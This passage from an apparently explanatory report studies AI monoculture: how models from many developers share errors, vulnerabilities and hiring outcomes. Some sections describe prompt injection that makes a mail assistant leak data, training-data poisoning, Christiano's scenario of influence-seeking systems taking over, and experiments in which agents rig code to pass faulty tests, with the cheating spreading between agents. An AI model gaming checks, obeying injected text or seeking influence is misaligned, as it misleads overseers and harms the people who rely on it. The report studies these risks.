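Netzwoche's *HSG und Zurich warnen vor schwer erkennbaren KI-Risiken* (2026) reports the same concern from the Zurich and St. Gallen study, that similar errors in separate systems may be noticed only when complaints, claims and lawsuits accumulate at different companies.

Something like this has happened in court filings, where lawyers have cited plausible precedents that language models made up. The legal researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of court decisions that deal with such inventions, and by the end of 2025 it held several hundred from many countries. The lawyers used various models and the invented precedents differed, so one defect in one model can't explain them all. The models shared a tendency to supply a reference when they had none. Courts discovered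 the problem because judges and opposing lawyers look up citations, whereas hardly any other use of AI involves an opponent who is paid to find mistakes.

Human review works well in that setting, since looking up a precedent takes a few minutes. It works badly for the screening tool because the reviewer sees only the applicants the model shortlisted. A retailer would also have to review a random sample of rejected applications. Instructions such as "do not penalise gaps in employment" can suppress only errors that somebody has identified or suspects, and a model may follow them imperfectly.

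There seems to be no well-documented large case in which one foundation model's error harmed people across many deployers. The closest is a lawsuit over hiring software. In May 2025 a federal court in California allowed applicants over forty to bring a joint claim that tools from Workday, a software company, had screened them out at many employers. Workday told the court that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in the period at issue. The court did not decide whether the tools discriminated, and the case does not depend on a foundation model. In *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI model failures*, Bolivar describes a reinsurance broker's warning that a flaw in a widely used model could cause losses across industries and countries at the same time, but this scenario is hypothetical. The lack of cases is only mildly reassuring, because individual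 deployers can't see the kind of error that would produce one.

### Security weaknesses and corrupted data

An attacker who finds a weakness in a model can try it on every product built on that model. Language models share one such weakness. They receive their instructions and the material they work on as a single stream of text, and can't reliably tell the two apart. Text in a document or email can therefore divert the model from its task. The software firm that builds a product on the model did not create this weakness and can't remove it.

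In June 2025 the security company Aim Security disclosed such a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that reads a company's emails and files. A single incoming email could have made the assistant leak internal information without anybody clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and said that no customer had been harmed. Because a great many companies used the assistant, the flaw could have harmed many of them at once, but the central repair also fixed it for all of them.

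A larger incident that August involved an AI product but did not depend on which model it used. Attackers stole digital keys from Drift, a sales chatbot sold by the company Salesloft, and used them between 8 and 18 August to copy customer records from other systems the chatbot could access. Google's security researchers estimated that more than 700 organisations were affected. For deployers, the lesson is that the data a compromised assistant can expose depends on what it was allowed to read.

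Corrupted training data would be slower and harder to find. If someone planted false or malicious material in a model's training text, the effect could stay hidden until a particular topic or phrase came up, and fine-tuned versions might inherit it. Experiments show that this can work, but nobody has publicly traced widespread harm to it. The closest candidate is a network of websites that publishes huge numbers of pro-Kremlin falsehoods, apparently so that AI systems will pick them up. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported in March 2025 that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's claims about a third of the time when asked about them. A study in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review* later that year used different questions and found a rate of only about 5%. It argued that chatbots cite these sites mainly on obscure topics that reliable sources haven't covered.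 If so, most of the problem lies in what chatbots find on the web when they answer, rather than in their training data, and choosing better sources would fix it.

A deployer has more control over this route than over most. It can limit which files the system reads, screen incoming documents, and require a person to approve any message that leaves the company. Instructions telling the model to ignore suspicious text help somewhat. Many firms also use a second model to check the main one's work, but Dung and Mai (2025) argue that multiple layers of protection make AI safer only to the extent that they fail independently. If both models have the same weakness, one cleverly written document may get past both.

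### Tendencies of the model itself

The last route differs from a repeated error because the model can do what the deployer asked but does something else. It might cheat on a task, hide a failure or resist correction. Since every copy has the same weights, a condition that brings out this tendency in one copy may bring it out in thousands. The deployer's tests may never have created that condition, so the deployer may not learn of the tendency until the condition arises.

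The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano describes the extreme version in *What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019). He supposes that training tries out huge numbers of ways of behaving and keeps those that score well. Some of these may amount to seeking influence. An influence-seeking system would score well because doing the job properly is a good way to be given more to do. Such systems would make themselves useful for years, and society would hand over more and more of its work until it "could not recover from a correlated automation failure". The systems would then have less reason to behave well.

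Christiano expects the breakdown to come during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. In his scenario, a few automated systems respond badly to the shock and make it worse. This puts more systems in circumstances unlike their training, and they fail too. Frightened people also make mistakes. Unlike an ordinary disaster, this one leaves behind powerful systems that pursue their own influence and that people probably can't get rid of.

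The scenario assumes that training produces systems that understand the world well enough to seek influence deliberately, and that developers can't tell them from honest ones. Christiano writes that he doesn't know how often training would produce such systems. The scenario also assumes that society has automated so much that people can't step back in, and that it has failed to respond to earlier, smaller accidents. He suggests that fixing small faults promptly could even deprive society of a medium-sized warning.

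In his scenario, the systems may be different models, but they act together because they all face the same shock and the same change in what they stand to gain. That seems the weakest step, since systems from different developers might well judge the situation differently. It would be more plausible in a monoculture, because copies of one model would tend to judge the situation alike. The cascade that follows requires only that the systems be brittle and depend on each other, even if none has hidden motives. The scenario, which has no precedent on this scale, combines a common cause with contagion, and either could occur without the other.

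Recent experiments separate the two parts on a small scale. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave programming problems to about 20,000 AI agents, programs in which a model carries out a task by itself. Each problem had one faulty test that correct code failed. An agent could pass every test only by rigging its code to satisfy the faulty one, which its instructions forbade. Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna.

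Only 7% of agents cheated when working alone, but 33% of agents in teams cheated in the first round, before any of them had seen a teammate's work. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the team's instructions, saying that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When that sentence was given to 68 solitary agents, 30 cheated, compared with four of 68 team agents who did not receive it. This is a nearly pure example of a common cause, because the agents had identical weights and read the same sentence but had no contact with each other. It also resembles the event in the earlier hypothetical example that hits each deployer with roughly even odds. Copies of a model don't all do the same thing under the same conditions, because models choose their words partly at random.

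In later rounds, each agent could read a record of its teammates' submissions, and cheating spread. Among agents who saw a cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Rejecting cheats reduced the spread but did not stop it. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who saw them also cheated. In networks of 256 agents, where each could see the work of six neighbours and nothing was labelled "accepted", one planted cheater started a spread from 11% of agents to 30% within three rounds.

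These results come from a single kind of task. When the networks moved on to a new problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rules. Models differed greatly. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat, so a team built on it would have stopped the cheating that spread through a team of GPT-5.6 Luna agents.

Similar behaviour has appeared outside planned experiments on cheating. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, describes a run in which Google DeepMind set 100 agents to work on 71 open mathematical problems. One agent found a way to fool the grading system. The trick spread through a shared library of successful submissions and then through direct messages, and some agents that had initially held back adopted it under competitive pressure. Other agents objected and reported it without human prompting. In a 2026 incident with OpenAI's test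 agents, it is uncertain how much the cheating spread from one agent to another. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* notes that agents were unlikely to find the message board where others discussed cheating unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. Their shared tendency to cheat came first, and the message board may have done little more than encourage it.

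A deployer can interrupt the spread of cheating among its own agents by deleting a cheat from their shared files instead of just marking it as rejected. Warnings also help. In one of Vaid's experiments, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat, but that number fell to 12 with one warning from an honest agent and to 2 with two warnings. Neither measure removes the common cause. If two hospitals bought their software from the same firm, and the firm's standard instructions contain the sentence about passing tests, their agents may start cheating in the same week without ever communicating.

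## How often different models make the same mistakes

Two hospitals that run models from different providers may still find that their systems make the same mistakes. Since 2022, researchers have studied this overlap mostly by giving several models the same questions and comparing the wrong answers. They almost always find that models err together more often than chance would predict. Researchers disagree about how to define "chance", and the definition affects estimates of how much a deployer could gain by choosing a different model.

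### Early experiments

Bommasani and colleagues, who devised the homogenisation ratio, tested it in 2022 on small conventional models, using records of 1,000 German credit contracts and a large set of US census data. They compared models trained on the same sample of records with models each trained on its own sample from the same source. Models that shared a sample generally failed the same people more often, although overall error rates were almost identical in the two cases. The difference in shared failures shrank as the samples grew, and in some runs it vanished or reversed. In the census data, the ratio was clearly higher for individuals than for racial groups, where it stayed near 1. An audit that looks only for bias against groups could therefore miss people whom every model fails.

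Their results for shared foundation models were mixed. In one experiment, models predicted whether celebrities in photographs were wearing earrings or a necklace. Some models started from CLIP, a foundation model for images, and others learned from the celebrity photographs alone. The researchers expected the models built on CLIP to fail together more often, but the models without it failed together most often. They suspect that those models all picked up quirks of the one photo collection, and that CLIP's much broader training helped the others avoid them.

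Text classifiers built on the language model RoBERTa came closer to expectations. Joint failure was highest when developers trained only a final layer on top of the unchanged foundation model. But a method that kept 99.92% of the original parameters gave about the same result as one that changed all of them, so the number of shared weights poorly predicts joint failure. The text datasets had no people in common, so this experiment could compare only how the classifiers treated texts grouped by gender.

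In *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023) used an audit of commercial AI services from Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM, Baidu and Face++ between 2020 and 2022. The services classified text as positive or negative, named the emotion on a face, or recognised spoken words. For each task, the audit compared three competing services, using eleven datasets in total. In every dataset, all three failed on the same item more often than they would have if their errors were independent. The table shows four of the datasets, with the figures expected by chance calculated from the published error rates.

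| Dataset | Error rates of the three services | All three fail, if independent | All three fail, observed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces (RAFDB) | 28.3%, 34.3%, 38.8% | 3.8% | 15.2% | 4 |
| Spoken digits (DIGIT) | 21.7%, 25.9%, 47.2% | 2.7% | 12.9% | 5 |
| Reviews (YELP) | 4.3%, 11.1%, 48.6% | 0.2% | 2.1% | 9 |
| Spoken digits (AMNIST) | 1.5%, 1.5%, 4.3% | 0.001% | 0.2% | about 200 |

The last row has by far the highest ratio but by far the fewest joint failures.

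Improving one service did little for the people whom all three failed. When a service improved from one year to the next, only about 10% of its newly correct answers were on items that both rivals got wrong, although such items made up 27% of the errors it could have fixed. For example, Amazon's error rate on one set of reviews fell by 2.5 percentage points. Its service began to classify correctly 78 reviews that all three had got wrong, but it also began to fail on 78 others that both rivals were already getting wrong.

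Toups and colleagues also compared two medical models with two dermatologists on 656 photographs of skin lesions. Both pairs failed together more often than chance would predict, and the dermatologists did so more than the models. Human judgement therefore doesn't guarantee independent errors. But the models' joint failures varied with skin colour. They were 8.2 percentage points more common than chance would predict on the darkest skin and 1.5 points less common on the lightest. The dermatologists' joint failures did not vary significantly with skin colour. The comparison is suggestive at best because it covers only two models and two dermatologists.

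### Hundreds of language models

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) made the largest comparison of language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. They used answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards, one with 71 models and about 14,000 questions, the other with 349 models and about 12,000. Good models often agree because both are right, so they looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong and measured how often the two chose the same wrong answer.

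When two models on Stanford's HELM leaderboard both answered a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Each question had three wrong options, so random choice among them would have produced agreement 33% of the time. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, where most questions had nine wrong options, pairs agreed on 42% of joint errors, compared with 13% for random choice. Almost every pair agreed more often than random choice would predict.

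On the Hugging Face leaderboard, sharing a developer raised agreement between models by 6.6 percentage points, and sharing a base architecture raised it by another 7.6. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, though the researchers knew of no public connection between the two. An undisclosed shared component would explain this, but so might a mistake in the leaderboard's records.

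More accurate models also had more similar errors. In the HELM regression, two models of average accuracy from different companies give the same wrong answer on about 60% of the questions they both miss. If both are one standard deviation more accurate than average, the figure is about 74%. Kim and colleagues take this as a sign that models are converging as they improve. Flaws in the test could also explain part of the pattern. The HELM questions come from MMLU, which has some questions whose official answer is wrong. Good models tend to pick the correct option on those questions, and the scoring counts their agreement as a shared mistake. Such questions make up a growing share of the recorded errors as models improve.

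Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same pattern with a different measure:

similarity = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. If they were independent, both would be right on 64% of questions and would choose the same wrong option on another 1.3%, so they would agree on about 65%. If they actually agree on 80%, they exceed chance agreement by 15 percentage points out of a possible 35, which gives a similarity of about 0.4. The full measure also uses the probability each model gives each option, so a narrow preference counts for less than a firm one.

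The researchers sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in its own group. This should reduce the effect of one model being a modified copy of another. Similarity rose strongly with accuracy, especially among models with extra training to follow instructions.

These overlaps matter to firms that use one model to check another. In both studies, a model judging another's answers tended to accept wrong answers it would also have given. Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark the answers of 39 models, and each judge favoured models whose mistakes resembled its own, even after controlling for the models' accuracy. One Qwen model gave a smaller Qwen model 71% and a more capable Llama model 67%.

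Kim and colleagues also tried a task closer to the retailer's screening tool. Twenty models from Meta, Mistral, Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI rated how well 60 CVs fit 30 job descriptions. The researchers rated 450 of these pairs by hand and treated the gap between a model's rating and theirs as its error, though people can reasonably disagree about how well a CV fits a job. The errors were strongly correlated, at roughly 0.65 for two models of average accuracy from different companies.

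The researchers then simulated a market in which every firm interviews its top quarter of applicants for the same job. If twenty firms ranked applicants at random, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview anywhere. If all the firms used one model, 75% would get none. When each firm used a model picked at random from the twenty models, about 20% got none. Using a mix of models therefore left far fewer applicants without an interview than using one model did, but far more than independent rankings would have. Some of that 20% may have been unsuited to the job.

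A second simulation let each firm hire one person. Firms did worst when they all used the same model. They did best with the newest model from each AI company, because the gain in accuracy outweighed the loss of variety. Applicants who found work got jobs they liked better when all firms used the same model, since strong applicants received several offers and could choose. Sharing a model also reduced the advantage of applying widely, with thirty applications making a match about twice as likely as one, compared with about seven times as likely when firms ranked applicants at random.

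### Forecasts and markets

Multiple-choice tests differ from the judgements that businesses ask models to make. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each give probabilities for 568 settled yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The correlation between their errors was 0.82 for GPT-4o and Claude, 0.75 for GPT-4o and Gemini, and 0.74 for Claude and Gemini. Spiro concludes that the three work as "a single oracle with noise". Removing questions whose outcomes the models had probably seen in training made almost no difference.

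These correlations look more alarming than they should. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for yes and 0 for no, so any two forecasters' errors on a question include the same outcome. If two people each pick a random number between 40% and 60% for every question, and half the events happen, both will be about 50 points too low when the answer is yes and about 50 points too high when it is no. Their errors will have a correlation of 0.99, although their forecasts are unrelated.

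The models had some skill, but they were far less accurate than the Metaculus crowd, and weak forecasts raise the correlation between models' errors. A fairer test would compare the models separately on questions that resolved yes and questions that resolved no. Spiro's comparison with human forecasters, whose errors typically have correlations of 0.1 to 0.3, is hard to interpret for the same reason, unless the human figures are based on the same kind of error. A simpler result without this problem is that all three models overestimated the chance of yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average.

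Spiro also tested whether people had absorbed the models' errors. On 179 questions that were open when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, the crowd's forecasts moved towards the models' later answers, but movement towards the truth explained the shift. The test was weak, with only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size Spiro estimated.

In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) had AI agents bet on the answers to 50 questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions. Each question had one right and one wrong answer. The agents bet in a prediction market, where traders buy shares in an outcome and the price serves as the group's estimate of its probability. The researchers scored each answer only as right or wrong, so their correlations avoid the problem in Spiro's measure.

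One study tested four small open models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, Mistral 7B and GLM-4 9B. The average error correlation was 0.68 between copies of the same model and 0.40 between different models. The latter is close to the 0.39 that Kohli found among nine language models acting as judges. By the formula for the effective number of independent agents, ten agents running one model are equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. Ten agents that all run different models would be equivalent to about 2.2, though this extrapolates from the four models tested.

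Adding more Llama agents to the market did not make it more accurate. A market of ten agents was right 67.6% of the time, compared with 70.2% for one agent alone, and markets of five and forty agents had similar results.

Begin and colleagues trace much of the correlation to preference training, in which developers train a model on pairs of answers to favour the better one. They compared Tulu 3 models before and after this step. The correlation between copies rose from 0.56 to 0.80 for the small model and from 0.47 to 0.75 for the large one. This is good evidence about copies of one model, but it can't show that preference training makes Claude's errors resemble Gemini's. Training that makes each copy answer less randomly will raise the correlation between copies, even if models from different companies become no more alike.

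### Weaknesses shared across a group of models

A model can also fail because somebody has deliberately written an input to break it. Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, published in October, measure how many different attacks it takes to break a whole group of models:

systemic robustness = smallest number of attacks that together break a chosen share of the models / number of models

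If one input breaks five of eight models and a second breaks the other three, the value for the whole group is 2/8, or 0.25. If each model needs its own attack, the value is 1. A low value means an attacker can reuse the same input against many products. The usual success rate doesn't show this because it measures only how easily each model breaks on its own.

The researchers applied the measure to distillation, which is training one model on another's outputs. Distillation can give models from unrelated developers a shared component that isn't listed in any supply contract. For example, DeepSeek distilled its R1 model into versions of Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama.

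One group in the experiment contained eight models from five developers. Before distillation, an attacker needed an average of 5.4 different attacks to break all eight. The average fell to 4.1 after the models were trained on outputs from DeepSeek-R1, and to 3.8 after further training on outputs from Claude Opus 4.6. In a group of five Qwen models and one Llama model, it fell from 3.3 to 3.1 after the R1 training and to 1.7 after the Opus training. Most of the drop came after the R1 training in the larger group and after the Opus training in the smaller one.

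Extra training can weaken a model's safeguards whatever the source of the data, and it takes fewer attacks to break a group of models when each one breaks more easily. In a third group, of ten small models, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues found that individual robustness fell by 5.3%, while systemic robustness, measured at 85% of the group, fell by 15%. The larger fall in systemic robustness suggests that the models' weaknesses became more alike as well as more common. A stronger test would give each model a different teacher and see whether the drop disappears. The number of attacks needed also depends on the search method, since a better search might break the same models with fewer inputs.

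### Evidence from hiring

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) studies real job applicants, using records from pymetrics, a company that sells screening tests to employers. The blogger elmerdata, in *Algorithmic Monoculture*, says the dataset covers about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers. Among people who applied to ten positions, the software recommended rejecting 4% from all ten, more than chance would predict.

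Part of the cause is that some employers use the same model. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* reports that 42 of the company's models screened applicants for more than one employer. If one of these models rejects an applicant at one employer, the applicant is automatically rejected at the others that use it. Applicants would have to send 25 applications to bring the rate of being rejected by every employer below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent.

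The study also compares its results with hiring before such tools. In an earlier experiment, researchers sent 83,000 applications to 108 large American firms. The share of applicants whom every firm rejected was almost exactly what independent decisions would produce. That contrasts with the dermatologists and weakens the argument that employers would have rejected the same people anyway. But the two datasets differ in much more than the use of software.

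According to elmerdata, the researchers reran 495 models on 939 applicants to see how each would have fared elsewhere. Even in this monoculture, they found no applicant whom every model rejected. Someone turned down ten times might have done better with an eleventh employer, if they had known which one to try.

The pymetrics tests use games rather than CVs, and their models are not foundation models. *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, the researchers' summary, notes that companies are building newer tools on language models and agents. The study also counts shared rejections rather than shared mistakes, because nobody knows which rejected applicants would have done the job well.

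*Generative AI Governance*, an undated preliminary abstract by Krishnan, Parasurama and colleagues, comes closer to the retailer's situation. The researchers used real applications to eight American firms from 2014 to 2018, including those of about 25,000 people who had applied for similar jobs at more than one firm. They fine-tuned a separate copy of Meta's Llama 2 on each firm's past decisions, then looked for applicants whom the firm had called back but its model would have rejected. The models wrongly rejected the same people across firms to a significant degree. Simpler models with similar accuracy but no shared foundation did not show this effect.

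This is the most direct evidence that a shared foundation model can cause outcome homogenisation in hiring, and it supports what Bommasani and colleagues expected to find in 2022. But the abstract doesn't give the size of the effect. An unmodified Llama 2 made errors that were uncorrelated across firms, but it was nearly useless at the task, so low correlation can be a sign of random answers.

### Hard questions or shared blind spots?

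Most of these studies compare models with a baseline in which each model has its own error rate, which is the same for every question. But some questions are harder than others, and that alone can make unrelated models fail on the same ones.

Suppose two models with nothing in common answer 100 questions. On 80 easy ones, each model has a 5% chance of error. On 20 hard ones, each has an 80% chance. On average each model gets 4 easy and 16 hard questions wrong, an error rate of 20%. If difficulty played no part, both would be wrong on 4 questions (0.2 × 0.2 × 100). In fact they will both be wrong on about 13:

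- easy questions: 80 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.2
- hard questions: 20 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 12.8

The correlation between the two models' errors is 0.56. Ten models with that correlation between every pair would be equivalent to only 1.6 independent models. On any single question, though, a mistake by one model does not make the other more likely to be wrong.

Difficulty can explain matching wrong answers too. On many questions, one wrong option is more tempting than the rest. If each model, when it is wrong, independently picks the most tempting of three wrong options about three-quarters of the time and otherwise picks one of the other two at random, two models will give the same answer on about 60% of the questions they both get wrong, which matches the figure from HELM.

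Jo tested this objection on the data from both leaderboards, together with Nikhil Garg, who had also worked on the study by Kim and colleagues. The new baseline came from the statistics of school examinations:

chance of a correct answer = F(a × ability + d)

Each model has its own ability, and each question has its own a and d. A higher d means an easier question, a measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones, and F is an S-shaped curve that turns the result into a probability. To account for tempting wrong answers, the researchers treated every answer option as a separate item. With this baseline, most of the excess correlation among the HELM models disappeared, and for some pairs it became slightly negative.

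That doesn't prove the HELM models are independent, because there is no outside measure of how hard each question is, and Jo had to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers. If every developer trained on the same mistaken web page, all the models would get a question wrong, and the method would label that question hard. Jo demonstrates the problem with OpenAI's models, which presumably share a good deal. When Jo analysed them on their own, their excess correlation was no larger than noise. It reappeared as Jo added models from other companies, whose different answers showed that the questions were not hard for every model.

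No single baseline for how often models should be expected to agree suits every purpose. Jo proves that a sufficiently flexible baseline can explain away any pattern of agreement. Researchers therefore have to say in advance which kinds of agreement they won't count as evidence of monoculture, and check whether their conclusions hold under other reasonable choices.

Human judgement can partly show whether models fail together because the questions are hard, since people can rate difficulty without consulting the models. Toups and colleagues used this approach in 2023. On skin photographs that both dermatologists diagnosed correctly, the two models failed together no more often than chance would predict, which supports difficulty as the explanation. On faces, the services failed together more often when human labellers disagreed about the emotion, but all three also failed on some faces that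 nearly every labeller found clear. Difficulty seems to explain much of the overlap, but not all of it.

Goel and colleagues had also considered difficulty. They found that models were only slightly more similar on harder questions and concluded that difficulty could not explain why similarity rises with accuracy. Jo's test instead measures how much correlation remains once difficulty is part of the baseline. Neither paper fully settles whether better models are really becoming more alike.

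The most reliable findings compare models on the same questions, so that difficulty is the same for every model. Kim and colleagues found more agreement between models with a common developer or architecture than between other models of similar accuracy. In the prediction-market study, copies of one model had a correlation of 0.68, compared with 0.40 for different models. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, Jo found two clusters of models that matched the models' origins rather than the subjects they were good at, and concluded that some monoculture is present there. The attack experiments are likewise reliable because they compare the same models before and after distillation. The shared models at pymetrics require no statistical baseline, because the same model gives the same applicant the same result.

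There is much weaker evidence that models from different companies share blind spots beyond what the difficulty of the questions would explain. Neither Spiro's correlations nor the 60% figure from HELM can establish that they do.

The cause of a shared failure makes little difference to the person affected. As Toups and colleagues point out, an applicant whom every employer rejects is out of work whether the case was hard or the models were related. The cause matters more to a deployer, because it affects whether adding another model would help. If two models fail together because they share training data, a third with different data might help. But when the cases are hard, even a completely unrelated model will fail on many of them, and the deployer needs something else, such as more information about the case.

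These effect sizes may also be out of date. The language models in the leaderboard, forecasting and market studies date from around 2024, and businesses now use much newer ones. Newer models make fewer errors on such tests, so joint errors should be rarer even if the correlation is higher. Current models also differ in some of their behavior, as GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Opus 5.5 did in Vaid's cheating experiments.

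## Whether one shared model is worse than many different ones

Models from different companies often fail on the same cases, so a deployer that avoids the most popular one gains less variety than it might expect, and it may give up some accuracy. The remaining variety may still be worth having. Critics of monoculture mostly use hiring as their example. They claim that firms that freely choose their tools can end up making worse decisions, that many separate judgements catch what one judgement misses, that a shared tool shuts the same people out everywhere, and that its mistakes then go undiscovered. There is a serious objection to each claim, and the researcher Manish Raghavan has worked on both sides of the debate.

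### Two firms and three candidates

The first claim rests on a theorem Kleinberg and Raghavan proved in 2021. In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool, in random order, and candidates accept any offer. Each candidate is worth the same to both firms, but the firms see only rankings that contain errors. Each firm can use its own evaluator or an algorithm available to both. The two firms' evaluators make independent errors. The algorithm is more accurate than either evaluator, but it gives both firms the same ranking.

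Suppose that Ana is worth 10, Ben 1 and Cleo 0. The Mallows model, one of several that Kleinberg and Raghavan consider, gives the chance of each possible ranking:

chance of a ranking = constant / accuracy^(number of pairs in the wrong order)

The constant makes the chances of the six possible rankings add up to 1. If the evaluators have an accuracy of 3, each pair in the wrong order makes a ranking a third as likely. An evaluator then puts Ana first 69% of the time, Ben 23% and Cleo 8%. With an accuracy of 3.3, the algorithm puts Ana first 72% of the time.

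When both firms use their own evaluators, the first to hire gets a candidate worth 7.15 on average (0.692 × 10 + 0.231 × 1), and the second gets one worth 3.11, for a combined value of 10.27. When both use the algorithm, the first firm's average rises to 7.39. The second firm has to take the runner-up in the same ranking, who is Ana 22% of the time and Ben 57% of the time, so its average falls to 2.74. The combined value falls to 10.12, even though the algorithm is more accurate than the evaluators and has not malfunctioned.

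The loss arises because the second firm is worse at correcting the first firm's mistakes when both use the same algorithm. If the first firm passes over Ana, a second firm with its own evaluator hires her 84% of the time, compared with 77% for a second firm that uses the same ranking as the first. Overall, Ana ends up without a job in 5.0% of cases with separate evaluators and 6.6% with the shared algorithm.

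Yet neither firm has a reason to stop using the algorithm. The table shows the average value of a firm's hire before the firm knows whether it will go first.

| | Rival uses its own evaluator | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own evaluator | 5.13 | 5.04 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 5.28 | 5.06 |

Each firm does better with the algorithm, whatever its rival does. If one firm went back to its evaluator, the combined value would rise to 10.32, the highest of any combination, but that firm would lose 0.02 and its rival would gain 0.22. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare the situation to Braess's paradox, in which a new road makes everyone's journey slower because each driver sensibly takes it.

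The general theorem requires two conditions. First, when two independent and equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the top candidate in either one must be worth more on average than that ranking's second candidate. This gives the firm that hires second a reason to use an independent ranking. Second, that firm must do better when its rival used a less accurate ranking.

The proof starts with an algorithm exactly as accurate as the evaluators. By the first condition, a firm whose rival uses the algorithm then prefers its own evaluator. The proof next raises the algorithm's accuracy until that firm does equally well with either. By the second condition, the firm would do better than this if both firms used evaluators. If the algorithm is then made slightly more accurate, both firms prefer to use it, but both are worse off than if they had both used evaluators.

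In the example, both firms choose the algorithm and end up worse off only if it puts Ana first between about 71% and 75% of the time, compared with 69% for the evaluators. If the algorithm is less accurate than that, one firm keeps its evaluator, and if it is more accurate, both firms gain from sharing it. The theorem guarantees that such a range exists for evaluators of any accuracy, but not that real algorithms fall within it.

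The conditions always hold in the Mallows model, but that model is crude. It makes confusing Ana with Ben as likely as confusing Ben with Cleo, although Ana and Ben are nine times as far apart in value. Under Plackett-Luce, another standard ranking model, sharing a tool has no effect beyond that of the tool's accuracy. Kleinberg and Raghavan even found a case with fifteen candidates in which the second firm does better with its rival's ranking than with an independent one of equal accuracy.

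The known losses are also small. The combined value falls by 1.4% in the example above and by about 4% in one from Kleinberg and Raghavan. With three firms and four candidates, they found that the value per firm fell from 0.552 to 0.551.

They left open how large the loss could become. Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026), in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, proved that the best achievable value is at most twice what firms reach when each picks the tool that suits it best. (This is Robert Kleinberg; the 2021 theorem is by Jon Kleinberg.) The result holds for any number of firms and tools. The proof starts with the people each firm would hire under the best possible choice of tools. If other firms have already hired people who account for at least half of that value, the actual result is at least half the best. If not, more than half is still available to firms that switch to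 the tools in the best arrangement. Since no firm wants to switch, the firms together must already be getting at least that much.

Kleinberg and colleagues call this bound reassuring. But losing half the value would be a disaster, so the reassurance comes mainly from the small losses in known examples. The proof also assumes that each tool is more likely to put any two candidates in the right order than in the wrong one. A tool that usually ranks people with a career break below weaker applicants violates that assumption. The bound loosens as such bias grows and disappears when the bias is extreme, so it is least reassuring about the kind of shared defect that worries critics most.

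### Many judgements against one

With many firms, the advantage of separate judgements can be far larger. *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2023) models a market in which all firms value the same qualities, applicants differ in which firm they like best, and there are fewer jobs than applicants. An applicant's score is their true value plus a random error. Firms that share an algorithm all use the same score for an applicant, while firms with separate algorithms each use a score with its own random error.

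The market then works as if all firms had the same pass mark. Applicants get an offer from every firm where they clear it and accept the one they like best. When each firm scores applicants separately, one good score is enough to get a job, so the pass mark has to be higher than with a shared score to keep the number of hires equal to the number of jobs.

Separate scoring by many firms sorts applicants very well. Suppose a single score has a 25% chance of putting a weaker applicant ahead of a stronger one. If ten firms score both applicants separately, and errors of every size up to some limit are equally likely, the weaker applicant's best score has about a 1% chance of beating the stronger one's best. Peng and Garg prove that, as the number of firms grows, only the best applicants get jobs, even if each firm's own scoring is much less accurate than the shared algorithm.

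As in the market that Kim and colleagues simulated, applicants who find work get jobs they like better under the shared algorithm. In this model they all get their favourite firm, because anyone who clears the pass mark at one firm clears it at all of them. The shared algorithm doesn't change how many people go without a job, but it does change which people do. A strong applicant with one unlucky score is rejected by every firm, while a weaker one with a lucky score has a choice of employers. Some strong applicants are both more likely to get their first choice and more likely to get no job, so whether they prefer the shared algorithm depends on how much risk they can bear.

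When firms share a score, applicants gain nothing by sending extra applications, which is an advantage where applications cost money. American colleges charge up to $100 per application, and applicants who sent fifteen or more through the main shared application system were two and a half times as likely to have attended a private school. Differences in how many applications people send also weaken the firms' case for separate scores, because someone who applies to many firms can be chosen over a better applicant who applied to fewer.

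Hedden and Raghavan accept that separate judgements are better when each is as good as the shared one. This is consistent with Raghavan's 2021 theorem, which showed only that sharing can do harm. But they doubt that real judgements are independent enough for the advantage to be large. Kathleen Creel, in the announcement of her talk for MIT LIDS's *AI4Society Seminar* (2025), says that human mistakes are fortunately varied. Hedden and Raghavan answer that hiring managers share prejudices too, such as tending to overrate attractive candidates and underrate people who speak with a foreign accent. The type of error also matters, because if very large errors are common enough, an applicant's best score depends almost entirely on luck, and hiring through many separate scores is close to a lottery.

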